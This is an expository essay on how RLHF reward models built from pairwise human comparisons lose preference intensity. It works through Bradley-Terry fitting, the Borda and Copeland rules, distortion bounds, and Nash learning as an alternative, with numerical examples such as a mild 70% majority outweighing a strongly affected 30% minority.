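# Recovering preference intensity from comparison data for utilitarian reward sums

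## What does a utilitarian sum need that a choice between two answers does not record?

Developers of language models rely on human comparisons to define a good answer. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. A statistical procedure turns many such picks into a numerical score, the reward, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high score. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A utilitarian reward is a score that adds up how much each person concerned gains or loses from an answer. Calculating it requires the size of each person's gain or loss, but a pick between two answers shows only which one the annotator preferred. Economists and philosophers argued over this gap long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

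### From a comparison to a reward

Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some interfaces collect more than a bare pick. Anthropic's annotators for early Claude models marked a point on an eight-point scale, and the public evaluation site Chatbot Arena offered a tie button. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the training data records only a winner and a loser for each prompt.

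That stage fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Linking scores to picks takes an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 6 gives it about 99.75%. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. In practice r is a neural network, so training on one pair of answers also affects the scores of answers that nobody compared.

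Last comes the training of the language model itself. In the version that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, write down, the new model maximises

average reward − γ · KL(new model, reference model)

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as, and γ sets the price of moving. The important word is "average". An average treats r as a magnitude. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, spell out what that commits a developer to: an improvement with a reward gap of 5 is worth exactly five improvements with a gap of 1. The annotators never expressed anything of the kind. They only picked winners.

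### Same choices, different gaps

Utility is a number that measures how good an option is for a person, with higher numbers for better options. Preference intensity, Δ, is the difference between two such numbers, which measures how much better one option is than another for that person. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses fruit to illustrate the difference between the direction and intensity of a preference. If someone picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, we know which fruit they prefer in each pair, but not which preference is stronger.

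The economist John Harsanyi drew the standard distinction. A utility function is ordinal, in the definition of Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, if it permits meaningful comparisons only between a person's utility levels (this option is better than that one). It is cardinal if comparisons between differences mean something too (this improvement is bigger than that one). Two invented people, Ana and Ben, show how much an ordinal record leaves out:

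| | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z | Gap X − Y | Gap Y − Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Ben | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Ana and Ben both prefer X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z. If neither ever makes a mistake, a thousand comparisons from Ana look exactly like a thousand from Ben. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to those choices doesn't recover how strong their preferences are. Once the scores are in the right order, each doubling of all the scores makes every recorded choice more probable, so no finite gap between them fits best.

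The difference matters when people disagree. Suppose a third person, Cleo, prefers Z to Y by 5 on the same scale, and a system has to give her and one other person the same answer. If the other person is Ana, Y wins by 9 − 5 = 4. If it is Ben, Z wins by 5 − 1 = 4. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, one for Y and one for Z, so they can't determine which answer has the higher utilitarian sum.

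A crowd isn't necessary for this trouble. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences in question as those of a single model developer, and they run into it anyway, because one model may be better on some prompts and worse on others. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B wins on two other prompts through better spelling and style, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins puts B ahead by two to one. Adding utilities puts A ahead by 99.6. From this Whitfill and Slocum derive a general result: no algorithm that sees only ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. (The result is about guarantees. A particular algorithm may still land on the right model in a particular case, by luck or because the gaps happen to be similar.)

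A gamble would reveal the difference between Ana's and Ben's preferences. Suppose each can choose either Y for certain or a coin flip between X and Z. The flip has an expected utility of 5 for both, so Ana takes Y, which is worth 9 to her, and Ben takes the flip, because Y is worth only 1 to him. Harsanyi gives the general form of this test, which rests on the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. A person's gain in moving from A to A′ exceeds the gain in moving from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. Intensity therefore has a behavioural meaning, at least for someone whose choices under risk fit the theory, but the ordinary comparison interface never offers the gambles needed to measure it.

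### What a change of scale leaves intact

Applying an increasing function to someone's utilities preserves their order. The function that sends 0 to 0, 9 to 1 and 10 to 10 is increasing, and it turns Ana's utilities into Ben's. If only the order is real, the two rows of the table therefore contain the same information.

Fewer transformations preserve cardinal information than ordinal information. Replacing Ana's u with 2u + 5 changes her utilities to 25, 23 and 5. The gaps are now 2 and 18, still in the ratio of 1 to 9. Only transformations of the form u → a·u + b, with a above 0, preserve both the order and the ratios between gaps. Keeping every ratio the same requires multiplying every gap by the same factor a, so the only other possible change is to shift the whole scale by some b. Even complete knowledge of Ana's cardinal utilities would therefore leave her unit and her zero arbitrary.

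Now add people up. Give each person i their own unit a_i and their own zero b_i, and compare the totals for two answers:

Σ [a_i·u_i(A) + b_i] − Σ [a_i·u_i(B) + b_i] = Σ a_i·[u_i(A) − u_i(B)]

Every b_i cancels, so a utilitarian doesn't need to know whether Ana's zero is the same level of well-being as Ben's. The a_i remain and act as weights. Multiplying everyone's utilities by 10 changes the size of the total difference but not its sign, while multiplying only Ana's by 10 gives her ten times the weight. A sum therefore needs cardinal utilities for each person and a common unit across people. As long as the set of people stays fixed, the sum and the average rank answers identically, so a developer can use either.

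Economists have long disagreed about whether different people's utilities share a common unit. Kenneth Arrow held "that interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). Amartya Sen replied, in effect, that orderings may be enough for a vote, but a planner who wants to rank outcomes by how desirable they are for society may need more. Even perfect data on each person separately would not determine which common unit to use.

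### Why anyone would want a sum

The best-known argument is Harsanyi's (1955) theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose each person's preferences over risky prospects and society's preferences over them all obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and treating people symmetrically makes the weights equal.

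Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities that describe choices among gambles. The utilities in the Bradley-Terry model come from choices among outcomes that are certain, and their size depends on how inconsistent those choices are. Aouad and colleagues appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as their target, but acknowledge in a footnote that their own utilities are of this second kind. No theorem guarantees that the two scales agree. An older objection, from Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, is that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities merely express a person's attitude to gambling and so carry no moral weight. Harsanyi rejected this objection, but anyone who accepts it has much less reason to add these utilities.

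Average utility is one standard among several. The principle that Rawls defended judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. When applied to utility, it requires comparing people's levels of utility, which a utilitarian can ignore, but not how much each person gains or loses relative to others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the project more broadly. It argues that the preferences people state or reveal may fail to track their welfare, so a faithful total of those preferences could still be the wrong target. It would rather have people agree on norms for each AI system, through procedures that may be prioritarian (extra weight for the worse off), egalitarian or contractualist (principles that the affected parties could agree to). These are serious objections, and better measurement of intensity would not answer them. One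 reason to favour average utility is continuity with standard RLHF, which already maximises an average that would be the utilitarian one if everyone had the same utilities.

### Seventy people who care a little and thirty who care a lot

Take a population and two answers, A and B. Seventy per cent of the people prefer A by Δ = 1, and thirty per cent prefer B by Δ = 6. The units are Bradley-Terry units, so someone in the majority would pick A about 73% of the time, and someone in the minority would pick B almost always. Assume for the moment that a unit means the same thing in everybody. The average difference in utility between A and B is then

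0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.7 − 1.8 = −1.1

and the utilitarian sum favours B. The case comes from Aouad and colleagues, who leave the minority's intensity as a free number M. With a 70/30 split, any M above 7/3 tips the average towards B.

If a developer asks a hundred such people for one comparison each and nobody errs, the dataset contains 70 votes for A and 30 for B. If the minority's intensity is then lowered from 6 to 0.6, the votes stay the same, but the average difference becomes 0.7 − 0.18 = +0.52 and the sum favours A. The usual method still fails when the Bradley-Terry noise is put back. A pooled reward model, which is a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons as if one person had made them, gives A the higher score even when the minority's intensity is 6.

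To find the 6, a developer has to observe something besides a single pick. The candidates are:

- Choice frequencies: how often the same person picks the same answer when the comparison comes round again.
- Graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better".
- Ties. If an annotator calls two answers equal, the gap between them is presumably small.
- Response times. Quick picks often go with strong preferences, though Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the annotator's own speed and the difficulty of the task blur the relation.
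- Stated amounts, in money or as shares of a fixed budget. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer.

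## How does a mild majority override a minority that cares more?

With Bradley-Terry noise, the seventy people who mildly prefer A pick it 73.1% of the time, and the thirty who strongly prefer B pick A 0.25% of the time. The labels that go into a pooled reward model carry no names, so all that remains of these people is the overall win rate of A:

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.0025 = 0.512

With a single pair to fit, the reward model has one free number, the gap between the two scores, and the best fit is the gap that reproduces the win rate. Solving σ(gap) = 0.512 gives a gap of about +0.05. A gets the higher score, although the average difference in utility is −1.1. (That is the result with unlimited data. With 1,000 comparisons of this pair, luck alone would put B ahead about one time in five.)

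How much a reward gap of 0.05 favours answer A over B depends on how strongly later training optimises the reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong optimisation can magnify small errors in the reward. Ideally, training multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/γ) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and γ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 73% of the time at γ = 0.05 and more than 99% at γ = 0.01.

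### Six times the intensity, twice the pull

The mild majority wins because σ is S-shaped, steep around zero and almost flat further out. Each person shifts the win rate in proportion to the distance between their own chance of picking A and one half, which is 0.231 for someone in the majority and 0.498 for someone in the minority. Caring six times as much therefore moves the win rate only 2.15 times as far. The combined effect of thirty people in the minority is 0.3 × 0.498 = 0.149, which is less than the 0.7 × 0.231 = 0.162 from seventy people in the majority.

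Nobody's distance can exceed 0.5, so a minority member at Δ = 6 has almost no pull left to gain. Varying the minority's intensity M while holding everything else fixed makes this plain:

| M | Minority's chance of picking A | Pooled win rate of A | Fitted difference | Average difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 59.2% | +0.37 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 52.6% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 51.2% | +0.05 | −1.1 |
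| 60 | almost 0 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −17.3 |

Aouad and colleagues work out when the two verdicts come apart for any two groups of this kind. Let a share α of the people prefer A by 1 and the rest prefer B by M. The average favours B when α is below M/(1 + M). The pooled model favours A when

α > (σ(M) − ½) / (σ(1) + σ(M) − 1)

As M grows, the right-hand side approaches 1/(2σ(1)), which is 68.4%. A majority larger than that wins however much the minority stands to lose. For M = 6 the pooled model gets the sign wrong for majorities between 68.3% and 85.7%, and for M = 100 between 68.4% and 99%. Aouad and colleagues state a simpler range, from 70% to 1 − 1/M, for any M of at least 3. Their range is empty until M reaches about 3.3, but it is conservative, because the failure begins as soon as M exceeds 1 and at M = 3 already covers majorities between 66.2% and 75%.

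### Many pairs at once

Reward models learn from a great many pairs, and one could hope that the distortion washes out across them. Aouad and colleagues show that in general it doesn't. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and each person by a vector v of weights on those features. The person's utility difference between two answers is then X·v, where X is the difference between the answers' features. A utilitarian wants the plain average of everyone's v. Fitting a single vector v̂ to the pooled picks instead imposes the condition

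E[σ(X·v̂) X] = E[σ(X·v) X]

where the right-hand side averages over people as well as pairs. Now suppose that X follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. A standard identity for Gaussian variables, Stein's lemma, turns each side into a vector times the average slope of σ, and what is left is their Proposition 1:

v̂ ∝ average over people of w(v)·v, with w(v) = E[σ′(X·v)]

The slope σ′(t) equals σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), the variance of a binary choice with probability σ(t). It is 0.25 at a gap of 0 (a coin flip), 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. The pooled estimate is therefore a weighted mean of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. The most decided people get the smallest weights, including any who are decided because they know the subject rather than because they care.

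Aouad and colleagues add that in the limit the people who care most "are ignored", which is an overstatement for Gaussian data. Even someone with strong preferences finds some pairs nearly equal, and the share of such pairs shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of the preferences. The person's weight tends to zero, but their pull on the estimate, which is weight times preference strength, levels off. If a mild person's utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1, that person's pull is 0.21. For someone with preferences six times as strong it is 0.38, and nobody exceeds 0.40. The thirty would still lose if the two groups disagreed in the same 1-to-6 proportion on every pair, because 0.7 × 0.207 − 0.3 × 0.382 is about +0.03 and the pooled vector would therefore point the majority's way.

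How often this happens with real annotators is much less clear. Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, play 200 personas built from survey interviews. The pooled model disagreed with the personas' average utility on about 12% of the pairs. Limited data may account for some of that disagreement, and the utilities were a language model's guesses at human ones. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted individual preferences to people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. None of the four datasets generally showed a weak majority facing a strong minority. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in strength, so there was little opposition to override. However, they measured strength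 by how consistently each person chose, and someone can choose consistently without caring much.

### Three options and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more than two answers, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks them by Borda count. Under this voting rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Dividing an option's points by the maximum possible gives its average win rate against the others.

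Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, no change to a single answer's score can improve the result. This forces the fitted win rate of each answer, averaged over its opponents, to equal its actual average win rate. But an answer's average fitted win rate rises with its score, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual averages. The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that each answer has a score of its own to adjust. A neural network trained on sparse comparisons only approximates this. (The central identity goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF.)

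To see what the rule does, add a third answer C to the 70/30 population. Let it be a clumsier version of B, which everybody finds worse than B by 1. The win rates are then:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51.2% | 61.9% | 56.6% |
| B | 48.8% | – | 73.1% | 60.9% |
| C | 38.1% | 26.9% | – | 32.5% |

B now comes first, with a fitted score 0.12 higher than A's. Nobody's preference between A and B has changed, and A still beats both of the others head to head. If C had been a clumsier version of A instead, A would have led B by 62.2% to 56.9%. Whether the minority gets its way therefore depends on which other answers the language model happened to generate.

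Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people choose without error, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile rank across people's orderings of all the answers. These ranks don't reflect how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. Ana and Ben both rank Y second of three options, so Y gets the same credit from each of them, even though Ana finds it nearly perfect and Ben finds it nearly worthless.

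Their example is an imagined chatbot for university applicants in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly convenient for most users but a serious loss for the few who could not afford to study without the grant.

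Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding breadth of acceptance over depth of support. Its advantage is that it tends to select compromises that no group strongly objects to, though the usual complaint is that these answers are bland. Few developers chose the rule on its merits. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the usual training objectives implement Borda count even when the designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

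### When only the direction counts

Pairwise majority rule puts A above B whenever more than half the people prefer A, so intensity has no effect. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's verdict and treat the split as noise. A pair that divides people 51 to 49 then looks the same as one that divides them 99 to 1. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Among A, B and C, A wins both of its contests and comes first if everyone votes for what they really prefer.

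The standard pooled model gives intensity some influence, but only because people choose inconsistently. A person picks A with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the utility difference and β, the choice precision, sets how sharply choices respond to it. In the 70/30 population, A's win rate at β = 0.5 is 45.0%, so the pooled model ranks B first, as a utilitarian would. The win rate rises to 51.2% at β = 1, 66.7% at β = 3, and 70%, the majority's share of the vote, when people are perfectly consistent. Intensity matters more at low β because choices then fall on the steep, nearly straight part of σ, where doubling the intensity almost doubles the choice probability's distance from 50%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally, for utilities that are linear in the features, that pooled RLHF turns into a vote count on each question as labelling errors vanish. In this example, training annotators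 to choose more carefully would therefore move the reward further from the utilitarian sum.

### Should caring more count for more?

Calling the result an override assumes that B should have won. Some democratic theorists would have chosen A. In 1960 the political scientist Henry Mayo wrote that a bare, lukewarm majority should overrule a passionate minority almost as large. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote the passage and complain that his only defence was that such cases hardly ever arise.

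A better defence starts from political equality. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) quotes the American political theorist Robert Dahl: "Majority rule is justified only as a means of achieving political equality." One person, one vote gives everybody the same say, while adding up intensities gives one member of the thirty as much say as six members of the seventy. If people differ in intensity because of temperament, calm people lose influence to excitable ones. A head count also avoids the need to measure feelings and gives no one a reason to exaggerate them.

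Dahl nevertheless thought this kind of case a real problem for majority rule. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he considered a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority that very strongly prefers another. "Probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation", he wrote (quoted in Kendall and Carey), but he doubted that institutions could do better. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes whose host does not vouch for them, he concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the intensity problem, including judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019) gives a reason from the same book: the minorities that a political system protects are too often the rich and powerful. A similar worry applies to reward models, because extra weight for intensity would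 in practice go to the people whose intensity the measurement happens to detect, who need not be those with the most at stake.

Some intense preferences are hostile. Right after their Pell Grant example, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose the thirty prefer B by 6 because A would help a group they dislike, and only 0.5 of the 6 comes from how the choice affects them. Counting just that 0.5 gives 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.55, so A wins instead of B, but a comparison label doesn't distinguish the 0.5 from the hostile 5.5.

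A utilitarian can answer the equality argument by pointing out that the equal weights in Harsanyi's theorem attach to people's utilities rather than their votes, so equal gains and losses count equally. Giving equal votes to people with unequal stakes makes each unit of a majority member's utility count six times as much as a unit of a minority member's. Kendall and Carey open with a domestic example of the same problem, in which two couples are deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four hardly care, while Mr Smith is exhausted and could not bear anything except staying in to talk. Letting him have his way seems both fair and sensible. But Kendall and Carey resist the general principle, and deny that preferences deserve to prevail "just because they are intense".

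The utilitarian answer to hostile preferences is to restrict what goes into the sum. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) argues for adding up happiness rather than preferences. Other people's welfare is already in the total, so including a preference that reflects pure concern for how they fare counts that welfare again. The same reasoning would exclude pure ill will. It wouldn't exclude everything that troubles the critics, because Ng still counts the happiness or unhappiness people actually feel at the sight of others, and a bigot's distress may be real. But a head count doesn't filter out malice either, since a mildly spiteful 70% wins every vote. The objection is therefore a better reason to restrict which preferences count than to ignore their strength.

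The utilitarian case is therefore strongest where the intensity comes from a concrete stake, as with the students who need the grant, and weakest where it comes from temperament or dislike. Neither side has much reason to defend what a pooled reward model does. With the intensities still at 1 and 6 and the split changed to 60/40, counting heads favours A, but A wins only 44% of the pooled comparisons and B gets the higher score. At 70/30, the sum of utilities favours B, but A gets the higher score. The higher score switches from B to A at a majority of 68.3%, a threshold that depends on the shape of σ rather than on any principle about whose preferences should prevail.

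## How much is lost by ignoring intensity, and when is nothing lost?

Because the pooled model ranks A first, the 70/30 population gets 1.1 fewer units of utility per person than B would have given it. Theorists usually measure such losses by a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, while a distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of what it could have had.

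Measuring the loss as a ratio requires a zero point for utility, although ranking answers by their utilitarian sum doesn't. If everybody's less preferred answer is worth 0 to them, A has an average utility of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and B has 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, 2.57 times as much. If the majority instead value A at 6 and B at 5, every gap stays the same, but the averages become 4.2 and 5.3 and the ratio falls to 1.26. The loss is 1.1 in both cases. Any figure for distortion therefore depends on where each person's zero is set, and in the worst cases most people's utilities tend to be close to zero.

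### Rankings without errors

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to judge voting rules. In the classical setting, every voter submits an error-free ranking of the options, and researchers commonly scale each voter's utilities to add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten options, everyone ranks option x second, and each of the other nine is the first choice of one ninth of the voters. If the rule elects x, it may have chosen something worthless, because the rankings are compatible with every voter valuing their first choice at 1 and everything else at 0. If it elects one of the other nine, say a, the voters who rank a first might value all ten options at 0.1, while everyone else values their own first choice and x at 0.5 each. Then a's average utility is 0.011 and x's is 0.456, which is 41 times as high. With m options, the same construction gives a ratio of 1 +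 m(m − 2)/2, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) summarises the general results. Every rule that names a single winner has distortion of at least order m². Plurality, which counts only first choices, achieves that order, though social choice theorists widely disregard it. The Borda count has infinite distortion, and so does every rule that elects an option whenever it beats all the others head to head. Both would elect x in the example. Choosing the winner by lottery can lower the distortion, but not below order √m.

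### Why errors help

People's inconsistent choices reveal some of the intensity that error-free rankings leave out. Gölz and colleagues take inspiration from a simple model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to its utility for them. An option's vote count is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility, even though each person votes only once. This works because the probability of a vote is linear in utility. In the Bradley-Terry model, the corresponding function, σ, is curved, and the loss depends on how far it departs from a straight line.

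Gölz and colleagues give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every option and assume that everyone makes Bradley-Terry choices with the same precision β. They let the number of people go to infinity, which eliminates sampling error. Since utilities differ by at most 1, β is also the largest gap a person can have between two options in Bradley-Terry units. The 70/30 population fits this model with β = 6.

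The main tool is a lemma that traps the curve between straight lines. Let L = 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, its average slope between 0 and β. Write ū(x) for the average utility of x. Then for any two options

β(ℓ·ū(x) − L·ū(y)) ≤ (win rate of x over y) − ½ ≤ β(L·ū(x) − ℓ·ū(y))

The right-hand inequality follows from bounding how far one person's chance of picking x exceeds ½. If they prefer x, the excess is at most βL(u(x) − u(y)), because the curve lies below its tangent at zero. Replacing L with the smaller number ℓ in front of u(y) can only raise this bound, and gives β(Lu(x) − ℓu(y)). If they prefer y, their chance of picking x falls short of ½ by at least βℓ(u(y) − u(x)), because between 0 and β the curve lies above the straight line joining its end points. The excess is then at most βℓ(u(x) − u(y)), and replacing ℓ with the larger number L in front of u(x)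 can only raise this to the same bound as before. That bound is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over people gives an expression in average utilities. Swapping x and y gives the left-hand inequality.

Now suppose x wins at least half of its comparisons with y. The right-hand side can't be negative, so y's average utility is at most L/ℓ times that of x. Written out, this factor is

L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

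which is about 2.53 at β = 5. Unlike the classical bounds, it doesn't grow with the number of options.

### A population that looks like coin flips

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee less than L/ℓ if each person answers only one comparison and there are many options. Their proof constructs a population whose choices reveal nothing. At β = 5, let 19.9% of the people value only option a, at 1. The others value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When a meets another option, the minority pick it 99.3% of the time and the majority 37.8%, which gives a win rate of

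0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.50

Everybody is indifferent between any two options other than *a*, so those win rates are also 50%. Yet *a* has an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others has 0.080, a ratio of 2.48. Moving the 0.1 towards zero and shrinking the minority to keep the win rates even brings the ratio up to 2.53.

Every comparison in the resulting dataset is a fair coin flip, so the data would look the same if another option took the place of a. A developer can therefore only guess. With ten options, a random guess yields an average utility of 0.092, which is a loss by a factor of 2.16, and the factor approaches the full 2.48 as the number of options grows. More annotators don't help, since the win rates are already exact.

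A second comparison per person helps, at least in principle. Suppose each person compares a with b and then a with c, and the two choices are independent given that person's tastes. The minority pick a almost every time, so a wins both comparisons for 31% of people, whereas any other option wins both of its comparisons for only 25%. A method that looks for such patterns could find a.

The usual methods don't look for them. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds, however many comparisons each person makes, for every rule that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses to all the others head to head. Both RLHF and its main rival in this literature meet this requirement. If the minority were slightly smaller, a would lose to all the others, and these rules could choose it no more often than a random pick would. B has the same problem in the 70/30 population, because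 it narrowly loses its only contest.

### What RLHF and Nash learning guarantee

The alternative is Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2024), which uses no reward scores and treats the choice of a policy (a probability distribution over answers) as a game. Two players each propose a policy, an answer drawn from one is compared with an answer drawn from the other, and each player's payoff is their win rate minus their loss rate. The goal of training is an equilibrium, a policy that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. Without a limit on KL divergence from the reference model, the equilibrium policy always gives the answer that beats all the others, if there is one, and mixes several answers if the win rates form a cycle. This unconstrained version is a voting rule from the social choice literature called maximal lotteries.

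Nash learning achieves the unavoidable factor L/ℓ exactly. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. By the lemma, that policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times the equilibrium policy's. The guarantee holds for any reference model and any KL limit, and it doesn't depend on how often each pair comes up.

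RLHF has a weaker guarantee. With no KL limit, it selects the Borda winner, which wins at least half of its comparisons against the field as a whole but may lose to the best option. The proof therefore has to apply the lemma twice, once to compare the winner with the field and once to compare the field with the best option, which squares the factor. Nobody has shown that the square is necessary. For large β, the true distortion is between β and β²/4.

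| β | Chance of picking the worst option over the best | Nash learning's guarantee (the unavoidable factor) | RLHF's guarantee, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest that 1% of the time, people might pick the worst option over the best. That corresponds to a β of 4.6 and a factor of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The 1% is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the 2.34 guarantee depends on it.

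A method with a better guarantee also doesn't always give a better result. In the 70/30 population, both Nash learning and the pooled reward model pick A, and the loss of 2.57 is within Nash learning's guarantee of 3.01. When the clumsier version of B is added, the pooled model switches to B, but Nash learning still picks A because A beats both other options head to head. The pooled model therefore does better here, despite its weaker guarantee.

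The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, whose leaderboard is based on one Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes of all its visitors. For large β, another language model on the leaderboard could be worth about β times as much to the average user as the top-ranked one.

### The exponential loss and the reply to it

With a KL limit, RLHF's worst case becomes much worse. Gölz and colleagues show this with a construction that uses three answers. For example, suppose β = 5 and 97.5% of people value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the remaining 2.5% value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Suppose also that c appears in the comparisons a thousand times as often as a or b, so the reward model learns nearly everything about a and b from their comparisons with c. Because the 2.5% strongly prefer b, it beats c 3.14% of the time, while a beats c only 3.00% of the time. So b gets the higher reward, even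 though its average utility is 0.025, against 0.195 for a.

This does no harm as long as the trained model can produce c, which has the highest reward and is also the best answer. But if the reference model splits almost all its probability between a and b, and the KL limit lets the trained model shift freely between those two but hardly at all towards c, RLHF moves to b and loses a factor of 7.8. At β = 10, with an even smaller minority and more lopsided sampling, the factor can reach 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially in β. The loss has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair needn't come from independent draws.

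In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the distribution that generates the compared answers and the reference model's own distribution. They analyse a version of RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range. In what they call a representative regime of the KL penalty, the distortion is of order β·B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If the distributions coincide, the distortion is at most a constant times β, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. In their plain-language summary, they describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

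The three-answer example illustrates what "extreme" means. Its KL limit is log 2, just enough to move from an even split between a and b to either one alone. That limit would stop the trained model from giving c even 1% of its probability only if the reference model produced c with a probability of around 10^(−33). Such a small probability seems absurd for a short list of answers but less so for long texts, because ratios multiply from word to word. If two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.17 at each word, always in the same direction, they differ by more than 10^33 after 500 words. The reply is therefore more reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers than for those who reuse comparisons of another model's. Even for the latter, a serious loss would require people's tastes to conflict in a particular way.

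### Low precision, agreement and separate answers

The factor L/ℓ tends to 1 as β falls to 0, because σ is almost straight over a short range. Very noisy choices can therefore reveal the average almost perfectly, although it takes many more of them. The error term in the finite-sample guarantee for Nash learning is proportional to 1/β.

Ignoring intensity loses nothing, at any β, if everyone has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows it. Let R be the average utility if each person received their own favourite answer, minus the average utility under the best policy that treats everyone alike. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that a policy which no permitted rival beats more than half the time falls short of the best common policy by at most (L/ℓ − 1)·R. With a shared favourite that the KL limit allows, R is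 zero. At β = 5, an R of 0.05 means a shortfall of at most 0.077. The kidney and food data that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, where people mostly agreed on the direction, are probably close to the case where R is zero.

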